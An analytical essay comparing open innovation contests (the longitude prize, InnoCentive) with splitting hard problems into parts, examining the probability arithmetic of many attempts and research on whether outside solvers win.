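# Open innovation contests and broadcast search as an alternative to splitting up hard problems

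## Posting a whole problem to many solvers, or splitting it up

In an innovation contest, a person or organisation publishes a hard problem, lets anyone attempt it, and pays for the best answer or for any answer that meets a stated standard. The more familiar way to handle a problem too big for one person is to split it into pieces, give each piece to someone suited to it, and combine the results. The two methods require different kinds of knowledge from whoever is in charge, and they fail on different problems.

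### The longitude prize

The standard early example of a contest is the British longitude prize of 1714. Navigators could find their latitude, or north–south position, by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. Longitude, the east–west position, was harder to find because it requires knowing the exact time at a distant reference point, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Book spotlight* (2025). The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a clock two minutes wrong gives a longitude half a degree off. Parliament's Longitude Act offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The top reward was more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages. The Act also provided for commissioners to judge the proposals.

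Isaac Newton, who advised Parliament and became one of those commissioners, expected the answer to come from astronomy. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, report that he thought only an astronomical method possible. That seems to overstate his evidence to Parliament. Royal Museums Greenwich's catalogue record of that evidence, *Copy of Sir Isaac Newton's opinion on methods for determining longitude*, lists three methods: a watch, the eclipses of Jupiter's satellites, and the place of the Moon. According to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*, Newton's objections to the watch were practical. He said that the ship's motion and changes in heat, damp and gravity would disturb it, and that nobody had yet built one good enough.

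John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, eventually did. His fourth timekeeper, H4, looked like a large pocket watch. Nobody in the 1750s took such watches seriously for precision work, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*. On its first trial voyage, to Jamaica, H4 lost five seconds, well within the two minutes allowed by the half-degree standard.

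Astronomers also found a solution. The German map-maker Tobias Mayer worked out tables of the Moon's motion, a problem Newton had failed to solve through three editions of the *Principia* (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2014). From 1767 the *Nautical Almanac* used those tables to let sailors find longitude by observation and calculation, and the commissioners paid Mayer's widow £3,000. The one posted problem drew two working methods from men with very little in common, and nobody in 1714 could have picked out either man in advance.

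The judging went less well. The commissioners decided that the good voyage to Jamaica might have been luck, and ordered a second trial, to Barbados. They put Nevil Maskelyne, a believer in the rival lunar method, in charge of the astronomy. In February 1765 they confirmed that H4 had kept within the strictest limits of the Act. They still recommended paying only half the reward once Harrison explained how the watch worked, and the rest, less what he had already received, once other makers had shown that they could build similar ones. Harrison thought they had changed the rules. The commissioners' demand was also reasonable, since a navy needs more than one good watch, but the Act had set a limit on error without settling what else a solution must do.

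### The terms

Researchers use the term *seeker* for the person or organisation that has a problem, posts it and pays for an answer. Here the seeker was Parliament. A *solver* is anyone who attempts the problem. Harrison and Mayer were solvers, and so were the people who proposed the many later schemes that the astronomer George Airy labelled "impracticable" when he put the commissioners' archive in order (Cambridge Digital Library, *Papers of the Board of Longitude*). Jeppesen and Lakhani use *broadcast search* to mean publishing a problem openly and letting solvers decide for themselves whether to attempt it, instead of looking for a suitable expert. An *innovation contest* is a broadcast search with a prize.

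*Task decomposition* means splitting a problem into parts that people solve separately and then combine. With either method, an *overseer*, who may be a person or a group, has to decide whether the resulting work is good enough to use. The overseer may rely on a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right. In the longitude contest, the commissioners were the overseer and the sea trial was their verifier.

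### What an overseer must know before splitting a problem

Discussions of decomposition usually start from the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, which the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon examined in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Simon lists six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can lay out in advance the possible states of the problem, the moves between them, the relevant knowledge and the effects of acting on the world, all with a practical amount of computation. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these marks. Simon saw no real boundary between the two kinds. In his view, the world mostly presents ill-structured problems, and people give them structure as they prepare to solve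 them.

His main example is an architect designing a house. At first the architect has no definite test of a good design and no list of every material or layout worth considering. The problem gains structure as the architect breaks it up, first into a floor plan and a structure, then into a roof and utilities, then into plumbing and heating. Each piece is manageable alone, but the architect may neglect the connections between them and not notice when a later decision undoes an earlier one. A good division keeps the pieces as self-contained as possible, but to find it the architect must already know which interactions matter.

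Simon found the same pattern in an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval staff set the speed, armour and range, and then about fourteen separate departments worked on parts such as the engines, guns, torpedoes and wireless. Each department's task looked quite well structured, but late in the process the departments generally found that their requirements overlapped and that the ship could not have the best of everything. They then settled on compromises at round-table conferences.

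Jeppesen and Lakhani draw a stricter conclusion from this literature, that ill-structured problems cannot be decomposed at all because nobody knows how the parts interact. Simon's own examples don't quite support that. His architect and his navy both decompose ill-structured problems, though this leads to clashes and rework. It seems safer to say that splitting a problem causes more clashes and rework as the number of interactions the overseer has failed to foresee increases.

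An overseer can also know how to recognise a solution without knowing how the parts of the problem interact. In Simon's example of theorem proving, a mechanical checker can settle whether a proposed proof is correct, so the problem has the first mark of good structure. Yet a solver may find the proof through an analogy or a body of knowledge that the original problem statement didn't include, so nobody can plan the steps beforehand. Similarly, Parliament could say how accurate a longitude measurement had to be without knowing whether the problem would turn out to be about clocks or about the Moon. An overseer in that position can give solvers a test for their answers but has no sensible list of parts to assign.

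Nickerson and Zenger (2004), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of the Firm*, argue that the complexity of a problem should determine how a firm organises the search for a solution. As Jeppesen and Lakhani summarise the theory, more decomposable problems are better suited to an outside market, while less decomposable ones are better kept inside the firm, where managers can allocate people and tasks themselves. Since a contest is a kind of market, the theory seems to imply that contests suit the same problems that an overseer could split up, which makes it harder to treat the two methods as rivals. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, similarly warn that a highly complex problem with ill-defined interfaces is unsuitable for a contest because coordination costs would be too high.

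Whether a problem is "whole" is probably relative. Longitude, for example, was one clearly bounded piece of the larger problem of navigation. Jeppesen and Lakhani say that a seeker needs a clear statement of the problem, or sub-problem, and a criterion for a solution before going to a market. The posted problem can still be very hard, and the seeker may have little idea how to solve it. On this reading, an organisation splits a problem as far as it understands it, and a contest is an option for a piece that it can describe and test but cannot divide further. *Closed or open innovation?* (Felin and Zenger, 2014) later put contests in a separate category from ordinary markets, partnerships and user communities.

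### The arithmetic of many attempts

The economic argument for paying for several attempts at one problem goes back to Richard Nelson at the RAND Corporation, which studied development policy for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

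*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out a worked example from Nelson's better-known 1961 article, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and reveals whether the design is good (a 40% chance) or poor (60%). Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the expected total time is 58 months. With two prototypes built in parallel, the chance that both are poor is 36%, and the expected totals fall to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third prototype saves more time but raises the expected cost, and is worth having if the Air Force values each month saved at $1 million.

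Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, which is to build one prototype and start another only if the first disappoints. Trying up to three designs in turn costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. Parallel attempts therefore mainly save time, at least when a second try can wait for the result of the first. A contest changes this calculation for the seeker, who pays only for success while the losing solvers bear their own costs.

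A contest also takes the number of attempts far beyond two or three. *Best-of-many* means collecting many independent attempts at the whole problem and keeping only the best. Suppose each solver succeeds with chance p. Then all n solvers fail with chance (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with chance

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 2%, the chance that at least one solver succeeds is about 18% with ten solvers and about 87% with a hundred, so the seeker can get a good result even when nearly every solver fails.

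The same logic applies to the many problems whose answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, because the seeker uses only the best entry. Terwiesch and Xu contrast this with a sales force, where the manager cares about total results and one excellent seller cannot make up for a hundred weak ones. If the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Each tenfold increase in entries raises the average best by less than the one before.

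How much less depends on how common extreme entries are. Terwiesch and Xu use a different curve, the Gumbel distribution, which has a fatter upper tail. Under that assumption every tenfold increase adds the same amount, about 1.8 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 lies about 5.4 above the mean. A seeker who expects a few freakishly good answers thus has much more reason to want a large crowd than one who expects entries to cluster. (All of this takes each solver's effort as fixed, although rivals can discourage one another.)

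Posting a problem to many solvers helps less when their results are correlated. Suppose again that each solver has a 2% chance overall, but that half the time the problem has a hidden feature that defeats everybody, perhaps because they all learned the same method. In the other half of cases, each solver's chance is 4%. A hundred solvers now succeed about 49% of the time instead of 87%, and adding more can never raise the figure above 50%. Correlation also matters when entries vary in quality rather than simply succeeding or failing. If half of the variance in quality comes from something all the entries share, the best entry's expected lead over the average shrinks by a factor of √0.5, or about 0.71. The expected lead among a thousand such entries is 2.29 standard deviations, less than among a hundred independent ones. Correlation is one reason to consider *knowledge distance*, meaning how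 far a solver's field lies from the field the problem came from. Jeppesen and Lakhani's data from the contest company InnoCentive are directly relevant to it.

### Choosing with an imperfect judge

The arithmetic so far applies when the seeker can tell which entry is best. Suppose instead that the judge scores each entry, and that the scores have a correlation of r with true quality, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is guessing. If both scores and quality follow normal distributions, the expected quality of the top-scoring entry is r times the figure for a perfect judge, because the highest score tends to be partly due to error.

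| Number of entries | Independent entries, perfect judge | Half the variance shared, perfect judge | Independent entries, judge with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

*Expected quality of the chosen entry, in standard deviations above the mean.*

A perfect judge with ten entries (1.54) does better than a judge with r = 0.3 and a thousand entries (0.97). The weaker judge would need roughly four million entries to match it. A seeker with a weak judge should spend money on better tests before publicity. The calculation also favors the weak judge because it holds r constant, whereas solvers who learn what the judge likes may raise their scores without improving their work.

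Right-or-wrong problems can be even worse. If the hundred solvers each have a 2% chance of being correct, and a verifier passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then on average two correct answers and about five wrong ones pass. A seeker who picks one of these at random will be right only about 29% of the time. Adding solvers doesn't improve this figure, because right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion.

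### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose an overseer can divide the problem into ten parts, and each part independently has a 95% chance of being right. If the whole works only when every part does, its chance of working is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Without a way to test the parts, even careful work on each one leaves about a 40% chance that the whole fails.

If the overseer can test each part and have someone make one fresh, independent attempt at any that fail, a part ends up wrong only when both attempts fail, which has a 0.25% chance of happening. All ten parts then succeed about 97.5% of the time, and on average only half of one part has to be redone. An overseer who could test only the finished whole would have to redo all ten parts after any failure. One such retry would raise the chance of success from 60% to only 84%, and it would take four complete attempts to reach about 97.5%. Retrying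 is a small case of best-of-many, and it takes far less work on a part than on the whole.

These figures all assume that ten correct parts make a correct whole, which Simon's architect could not rely on. Ten parts form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of an unforeseen clash, the chance of no clash is about 64%, and the 97.5% falls to 62%. Checking the parts one at a time would miss these clashes, because each part is fine by itself, so the overseer has to test the assembled answer.

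## InnoCentive: laboratory problems posted to outside scientists

InnoCentive runs broadcast searches for other firms. It began in an internet incubator at the drug maker Eli Lilly and opened in June 2001. Its early clients had large research laboratories, in industries such as drugs, chemicals and consumer goods. Their own scientists had already failed to solve most of the problems they posted, sometimes after several years of work. Jeppesen and Lakhani used InnoCentive's records and a survey to find out who wins such contests, a question they said nobody had yet examined.

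### From problem statement to prize

The seeker's scientists first work with InnoCentive's scientific staff to write a two- or three-page statement of the problem. It gives the details, the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize in terms that people outside the field can follow. It also specifies the form of the answer. A "paper" problem calls for a written case for why a solution should work, while a "reduction to practice" problem requires the solver to do the experiment and send in the data, the chemical or the organism. In the period that Jeppesen and Lakhani studied, 58% of the problems required reduction to practice.

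InnoCentive then emails its registered solvers, who numbered up to 80,000 during the study. Anyone with internet access could register by giving a name, an email address and a list of scientific interests. Solvers first see only an abstract, and must accept an agreement on confidentiality and ownership of the solution before they can read the full statement. They work without knowing who else is trying or how many people have submitted.

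InnoCentive checks that each submission meets the formal requirements and forwards it to the laboratory that posted the problem. The scientists there don't know who wrote it, and the solver doesn't know which firm is reading it. They can award one prize, several or none. A winner receives the money and transfers the rights to the solution, after InnoCentive has confirmed that the winner's employer has no claim on it. (In two cases the employer refused, and the researchers left those cases out.)

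A seeker could read a good solution, reject it and use it anyway. InnoCentive's contracts therefore forbid seekers from using anything in a rejected submission, and allow InnoCentive to audit their laboratories.

### What happened to 166 problems

Between June 2001 and January 2005, 26 firms from ten countries posted 166 problems. The prizes ranged from $2,000 to $105,000 and averaged just under $30,000. The firms declared 49 of the problems (29.5%) solved, and the winning solutions arrived on average 84 days after posting.

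About 241 people opened the typical problem statement, and 10 submitted a solution. Over the whole period, 14,659 people opened at least one statement, 993 submitted something and 59 won. The seekers paid 75 prizes for roughly 1,640 submissions, about one for every 22. Judging was manageable because most people who read a problem decided not to submit a solution.

The 29.5% figure is hard to judge. In *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, an earlier paper on the same contests, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) call the result noteworthy because so many of the laboratories had failed, but they had no comparable figure for ordinary research. Two of the four authors worked for InnoCentive. Nobody outside the firms knew how they had picked the problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge that the firms may have posted the ones that looked easiest for an outsider to solve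 or mattered least to their strategy.

The overall rate also hides large differences between fields.

| Field | Problems | Average number of people opening each | Average submissions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis | 71 | 223 | 9 | 22 (31%) |
| Formulation | 27 | 220 | 10 | 8 (30%) |
| Analytical chemistry | 16 | 314 | 13 | 1 (6%) |
| Polymers | 13 | 254 | 8 | 1 (8%) |
| Biochemistry | 11 | 269 | 6 | 0 |
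| Biology | 7 | 236 | 9 | 5 (71%) |
| Molecular biology | 7 | 116 | 3 | 2 (29%) |
| Four smaller groups | 14 | 311 | 16 | 10 (71%) |

*Problems posted on InnoCentive from 2001 to 2005, from the figures in Lakhani and colleagues.*

The analytical and biochemical problems attracted more readers than the synthesis problems, but solvers made almost no progress on them. Solvers did well on the biology problems, but three of the seven were quite easy to answer because they asked only for five suggested biological targets for treating obesity, inflammation or bacterial infection. A problem counts as solved if the seeker paid, so the solve rate depends on how much the seeker required of a solution.

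Solved problems received 16.8 submissions on average and unsolved ones 7.0. This could be because more submissions give more chances of a good one, or simply because easy problems attract more entries. Lakhani and colleagues ran a regression on 132 problems to find what else distinguished the solved ones. The best predictor was the number of different scientific interests among the people who submitted. An increase of one standard deviation in that number went with a 39% higher chance of a solution. Problems were also more likely to be solved when each person listed only a few interests, which suggests that a mixture of specialists is more useful than a group of generalists. Once the regression included both measures, the number of submissions no longer predicted whether a problem was solved.

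This fits the idea that a seeker gains most from attempts that don't all fail for the same reason. But each extra submission tends to add new interests, so it is hard to separate the effect of more submissions from the effect of more varied interests. The number of submissions predicted success in the researchers' simpler models, and stopped doing so only once they added both measures of interests.

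A contest that attracts solvers from many fields may still be won by someone from a field close to the problem. One drug company wanted a biomarker, a measurable sign that would identify a particular group of patients. The problem drew interest from 739 solvers in more than 15 fields, who sent in 30 proposals. The winner was an Argentine scientist trained in molecular biology, a field where one might have expected to find a solution.

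### Testing whether outsiders win

Jeppesen and Lakhani expected two kinds of outsider to do well: people from other technical fields and people whom the scientific establishment had kept at its edges. They argued that both would bring methods the seeker's specialists hadn't tried. They used being a woman as a stand-in for the second kind, citing research on the exclusion of women from the core of scientific life.

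To test this, it isn't enough to compare winners with losers, because both groups chose to enter. If women tend to submit only when they are very sure of a solution, for example, they will win more often even if they are no better at solving problems. The researchers therefore used a two-stage statistical model, a variant of one that the economist James Heckman developed for samples in which people select themselves. The first stage estimates who submits:

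chance of submitting = a function of the prize, whether the problem needs laboratory work, the match with the person's listed interests, the number of problems opened before, gender and ethnicity

The second stage estimates who wins among those who submitted:

chance of winning = a function of knowledge distance, gender, familiarity with similar problems, the number and match of listed interests, hours spent, and a correction carried over from the first stage

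The first stage covered 12,786 people who had opened a problem. InnoCentive didn't record gender or ethnicity, so the researchers inferred both from names with IBM software. The second stage covered 320 people who had submitted a solution and filled in a survey, and 39 of them had won. The survey asked them to rate the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it).

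Solvers who rated the problem as further from their field were more likely to have won, with each step on the scale raising the chance of winning by a reported 3.3% (apparently meaning percentage points). Being a woman raised it by 23.4%, though women were less likely than men to submit a solution. Lakhani and colleagues report that winners had spent about 74 hours on their solutions and other solvers about 36.

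### How firm the distance result is

The estimate of 3.3% is significant only at the 10% level. If distance made no difference, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time. About a tenth of the respondents had worked in teams, and the survey hadn't asked about their teammates' expertise. When Jeppesen and Lakhani removed these respondents, the coefficient on distance fell slightly and its p-value rose from 0.05 to 0.11. They attributed this to the smaller sample, which is plausible, but it also shows how little data supports the result. Without adjustments, the correlation between distance and winning is only 0.088, so distance by itself accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who won.

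"Distant" is also relative here, because the comparison is mostly between people who were near the problem and people who were somewhat less near. The average rating was 2.9, closer to "inside my field" than a problem at the boundary would be, and about 65% of the respondents had doctorates. The typical entrant was a trained scientist working on a problem fairly close to their own field.

The solvers rated the distances themselves after the contests ended, and nobody checked the ratings against the solvers' CVs. A winner may remember a problem as further from their field than it was, or a loser may be reluctant to admit that they lacked the expertise. The researchers note that people in high-status fields might also judge distances differently from people in low-status ones, but they think highly trained people who had spent a week on a problem could judge the distance accurately.

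Self-selection is harder to deal with, and the two-stage model does so only partly. The thousands of people who opened a problem but went no further were never asked how far it was from their field, so the first stage could not include distance. If people from remote fields submit only when they have spotted something promising, the model cannot separate the benefit of distance from the benefit of having spotted it. Jeppesen and Lakhani say that their finding applies only to people who selected themselves. They suspect that the full relationship between distance and success is an upside-down U, but that the people furthest from a problem, who would do badly, never enter.

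The correction has its own weaknesses. It works best when some of the first-stage factors affect who submits without affecting who wins. Here those factors include the prize and the need for laboratory work, which the researchers describe as possible signs of a difficult problem, and such a problem is presumably harder to win. The researchers also count only 320 of the 12,786 people as having submitted, although 993 did, so the first stage seems to estimate who both submitted and answered the survey.

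About two-thirds of winners gave usable survey replies, compared with 30% of the other submitters. Of the problems the survey covered, 39.7% had been solved, compared with 16.4% of the rest. The researchers tested whether this imbalance distorted the gender result and found no sign that it did. They could test the distance result only with a rough substitute, the match between a solver's listed interests and the problem's discipline, and again found nothing significant.

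The gender result looks stronger in the model than in the raw counts. Among survey respondents, 7 of 32 women (22%) and 32 of 288 men (11%) had won. Among all 993 submitters, 9 of 113 women (8.0%) and 50 of 880 men (5.7%) won, a gap that chance could easily produce. Jeppesen and Lakhani offer several reasons women might do better, including that women who enter are more confident of their answers or more talented than the average man who does. Those would be effects of who enters, not benefits of an outsider's point of view.

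The data modestly support the claim that people a little outside a field can solve its problems at least as well as people inside it, but they don't show that a seeker should look for the most remote specialists. Later researchers have tested knowledge distance with better measures.

### Old methods in new places

One case shows what crossing a field boundary involved in practice. A seeker wanted a food-grade polymer delivery vehicle, meaning an edible material that carries another substance. Four people won prizes for it: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin. Each used a mechanism that was ordinary in their own line of work but new to the seeker. It appears to have been the only one of the thirteen polymer problems that anyone solved. At least one winner came from a field close to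 the problem, though, since the drug specialist already worked on delivery.

In the other case, a drug-research laboratory had noticed an abnormality in a study, but neither the laboratory nor leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm could tell what it meant for the drug's toxicity. After the firm posted the problem, a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the study of protein structure through crystals, solved it within weeks using methods common in her field.

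This may be less surprising given that the posted problems included a $5,000 toxicology problem about crystal-like structures ("paracrystalline arrays") in mitochondria. If she solved that one, a crystallographer was a natural person to ask, and the firm had missed her because it had classed the problem as toxicology. Knowledge distance would then partly measure how a seeker has labelled a problem.

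InnoCentive came to label its problems with scientists from other fields in mind. In *Are You Solving the Right Problem?*, Spradlin (2012), then the company's chief executive, describes a contest for the Oil Spill Recovery Institute. Oil becomes so thick in subarctic water that crews struggle to pump it out of barges. The institute described this as a viscosity problem, without mentioning oil cleanup or using the petroleum industry's vocabulary. A chemist from the cement industry won $20,000 for adapting a piece of construction equipment to vibrate the oil and keep it flowing.

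In the survey by Lakhani and colleagues, 72.5% of 40 winners said they had likewise built on earlier solutions, either their own or other people's. They rarely submitted these unchanged, and 55% had made major modifications. Still, this looks more like transferring known methods than inventing new ones, which helps explain how one person could solve in a week or two of work a problem that had occupied a laboratory for years. Other submitters reported much the same pattern, so winning depended on whether the old solution fit the problem, not just on having one to adapt.

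The second stage of Jeppesen and Lakhani's model weakly supports the same conclusion. It holds familiarity constant, comparing people who had seen similar problems about equally often, and the apparent advantage of distance is strongest in that comparison. The most useful outsider may be someone who has seen nearly the same problem described in different terms.

### Problems that were already pieces

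InnoCentive's record does not seem to show that posting whole problems works better than splitting them up, because firms appear to have done the splitting before they posted. Of the 166 problems, 71 were synthesis problems, and in most of these the seeker drew a particular molecule and asked for an efficient way to make it. Others asked for a strain of yeast with certain genes knocked out, a laboratory test for one compound, or an enzyme stabiliser that works at high pH. One $5,000 problem asked only for a commercial supplier of magnesium oxide. Each of these makes sense as one step in a larger programme to develop a drug or a product, and someone inside the firm had already worked out that the programme needed that step.

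Some seekers divided the work further by stage. One German laboratory offered $15,000 for a written proposal on how to make an acrylic acid polymer and $60,000 for a method the solver had shown to work.

Splitting up a problem before posting it is normal under InnoCentive's own guidance. Spradlin's checklist for writing a problem statement includes the question "Is the problem actually many problems?" Bonadio, in an article on the company's method, describes a challenge as a part of a larger innovation project that a firm can separate from the rest and usually make "portable".

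Spradlin's example of Prize4Life, a charity concerned with the nerve disease ALS, shows how much can depend on which part of a problem a contest sets out to solve. The charity saw that drug trials were slow and expensive partly because doctors couldn't track the disease accurately, so it offered a prize for a biomarker of the disease's progression rather than for a cure. It also had a much clearer test for a biomarker than for research towards a cure. In 2011 it paid $1 million to a researcher in Boston who measured changes in an electrical current passing through muscle.

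Firms can also post the wrong part of a problem, and a contest does very little to catch this mistake because it mainly tests the answers. Spradlin gives the example of a company that comes to InnoCentive for a lubricant because it is running its machines in ways their makers never intended. Solvers might well find the lubricant, but the company might still have been better off with a different manufacturing process.

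Jeppesen and Lakhani similarly suggest that the high failure rate may mean either that a firm has divided its work badly, leaving too many hidden interactions inside the posted problem, or that it has framed the problem in a way that rules out a solution. This is conjecture, since they had no data on how the firms had divided their projects. The prize may also have been too small, the right person may never have seen the email, or the chemistry may be impossible. If Jeppesen and Lakhani are right, a contest depends on how well the firm divided the work beforehand. They also propose letting outsiders help define problems, since a solver who succeeds with an unexpected method may have understood the problem differently from the seeker.

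In a few cases, the seekers accepted non-overlapping partial solutions from different solvers and combined them into a full one. They had posted each problem whole and learned how to divide it only when the solutions came in.

### InnoCentive since the study

Spradlin reports that InnoCentive's success rate rose from 34% in 2006 to 39% in 2009 and 57% in 2011. He credits better-written problems and a better community of solvers. The company had also moved beyond the highly specific technical problems of its early years, so some of the rise may come from a change in the kinds of problems posted.

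Wazoku, a London company that sells software for collecting and managing ideas, bought InnoCentive in July 2020 from two venture capital firms, Spencer Trask Ventures and Lilly Ventures. MergerLinks (2020) reports that the parties did not disclose the price. The network had almost 500,000 solvers at the time, according to Daily Research News Online's *Funds and Acqusition for Innovation Platform Wazoku* (2020). Wazoku first put InnoCentive under its own brand, then brought back the old name in June 2025, now spelled Innocentive.

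When it announced the change, Wazoku (2025) said that Innocentive had paid out $60 million and solved more than 2,500 challenges "at a success rate of 80%". That can hardly be the rate over the company's whole history. Spradlin counted more than 2,000 problems by 2012, and even at 57%, the highest success rate he gives, about 860 of those would have gone unsolved. Solving 2,500 at a rate of 80% would mean only about 625 failures in 25 years. The 80% may cover only recent contests, or rest on a looser definition of success.

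The size of the crowd is also unclear. CMOtech UK's *Innocentive brand returns as global crowdsourcing marks 25 years* (2025) gives more than 700,000 members, some of whom joined in 2022 when Wazoku took over the 120,000-member Climate CoLab community from MIT. By August 2026, Innocentive was advertising more than a million solvers to business clients, while another of its pages gave both "millions" and "over 700,000". The total probably matters less than it seems to, since only 241 solvers opened a typical problem when InnoCentive had up to 80,000 registered.

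By 2026 the company was also selling alternatives to broadcast search. It advised clients to look through existing solutions first and to post a challenge only if nothing fitted. To help with that search, it had trained an AI system called Jen on more than 20 years of its problems and solutions. If most winning answers adapt something that already exists, this order is sensible, and a good search system could do some of the work that the crowd used to do. A new marketplace was much closer to looking for a suitable expert than to asking everyone. Innocentive described it as "Curated, not crowded" and invited selected companies to pay $150 for one of five places in each market segment.

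The open contests also continue, often with vaguer questions than the early ones. In April 2026 Innocentive and the programming-contest company Topcoder closed a call for written proposals on where AI will disrupt business technology. It was the first part of a series that Topcoder's *Innovation Builders* describes as a three-stage pipeline from insight to prototype to market. Another contest, which ran until 1 November 2026, asked for a distinctive "sonic identity" for the University of East London. The university had to judge the entries by ear, whereas a chemist can test a proposed synthesis by running it and measuring the product.

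## Later evidence on outside solvers, and NASA's trial

Jeppesen and Lakhani based their finding that distance helps a solver on 39 winners. Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, took a second sample from InnoCentive. They wrote to 3,005 people who had entered its scientific contests between December 2009 and May 2012, and based their analysis on 230 whose contests already had a winner. These solvers rated their distance from the problem on the same seven-point scale.

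This time distance made no difference by itself. The odds ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29), where 1 means the odds of winning don't change as distance rises. If that figure is per step on the scale, the earlier estimate of 3.3 percentage points would correspond to an odds ratio of roughly 1.3, at the upper edge of the interval.

The two analyses also made different comparisons. Jeppesen and Lakhani compared people who were equally familiar with similar problems, while Acar and van den Ende did not hold familiarity constant. Their more distant solvers had less experience with similar problems (a correlation of −0.40), which may have cancelled out any advantage outsiders gained from bringing different methods.

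### Effort and focus

The hours a solver put in mattered more. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of hours multiplied the odds of winning by 3.45, although the confidence interval is wide (1.31 to 9.10).

Acar and van den Ende had predicted that distance from the problem would help only when combined with a particular way of working, so they also asked how wide a range of fields each solver had drawn on. Among people who worked long hours, outsiders did best when they drew on a narrow range of knowledge, while people close to the problem did best when they drew on a wide one. Among people who put in little time, distance hardly mattered. The interaction between distance, time spent and range of knowledge was statistically significant (p = 0.008).

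This fits the winners of InnoCentive's food-polymer contest, who each adapted one mechanism from their own trade. But the solvers reported their hours and range of sources afterward. Long hours on one approach could be a result of having found a good idea, since someone whose idea is working has a good reason to keep going with it.

Acar and van den Ende fitted linear effects, so they could not test Jeppesen and Lakhani's suspicion that distance helps only up to a point. With only 12 women in the sample, they could not say much about the gender result either.

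### An experiment without self-selection

In both InnoCentive samples, people chose which problems to enter. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, removed that choice. They recruited 71 carpenters, 71 roofers and 71 inline skaters, mostly from national registers and clubs. All three groups use safety gear so uncomfortable that people leave it off: breathing masks for carpenters, safety belts for roofers and kneepads for skaters.

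Student interviewers telephoned each person, described all three problems in random order, and allowed about five minutes per problem. Everyone therefore answered once as an insider and twice as an outsider, so differences in talent between insiders and outsiders cannot explain the results. Eight experts then rated the 639 ideas without knowing who had suggested them.

Outsiders' ideas were 0.19 standard deviations more novel and 0.22 less useful than insiders' ideas. If the ratings follow normal distributions, a random outsider's idea would be more novel than a random insider's about 55% of the time, and less useful about 56% of the time. Both effects were larger when the outsider's field was further from the problem's field. They were smaller when roofers and carpenters, who are both craftsmen, swapped problems than when either group swapped with the skaters.

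The gain in novelty was larger among the most novel ideas, which matter most in a contest. It was close to zero at the 25th percentile, 0.41 standard deviations at the 85th and 0.34 at the 95th.

Nobody built or tested these ideas, and five minutes on the telephone is very different from weeks in a laboratory. Even so, the experiment suggests why later InnoCentive data might show no overall benefit from distance. Seekers there pay for answers that are both new and workable, and outsiders' answers may be newer but less workable to about the same degree. If so, outsiders are most useful to a seeker who wants unfamiliar ideas and has the staff to make them practical.

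### Getting outsiders to enter

Solvers from distant fields are also harder to attract. Ihl, Kleer and Reerink, in *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, measured distance by comparing more than 900,000 scientific papers with requests for proposals in nanotechnology. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups documents by their vocabulary, rather than people's own ratings. They then showed scientists randomly assigned requests, some near their field and some far from it, and asked on what terms they would submit a solution.

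The scientists gave less attention to the distant problems. To take one on, they wanted a larger award and the right to license their invention to other firms. This supports Jeppesen and Lakhani's guess that most of the people furthest from a problem never enter. A seeker who wants them to enter may therefore have to pay more.

The seeker can also be far from the problem. In *Attracting solutions in crowdsourcing contests*, Pollok, Lüttgens and Piller (2019) found that, across 637 projects, participation was highest when the problem lay at a moderate distance from what the seeker already knew. They argue that distance affects how well a seeker can write the problem statement. High-status seekers who gave their names could attract solvers at any distance. These results concern how many solvers take part, and don't show that moderately distant solvers are more likely to win.

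Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, looked at social distance instead. Climate CoLab, MIT's contest platform for climate proposals, offered rewards to anyone who referred a winner and to whoever had referred that person. Three of the five authors who arrived through a chain of referrals became finalists, compared with 13 of the 52 whom members or staff recruited directly. With only five authors in the first group, this is weak evidence (p = 0.129).

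### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known theoretical argument for outsiders comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. Their model has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and a single best one. From any solution, a solver either moves to another that is at least as good or stays there. Group members work in relay, each starting where another got stuck, until nobody can go further.

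Hong and Page make three main assumptions:

- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution short of the best, at least one type of solver can move on.
- One type of solver has a higher average result than all the others.

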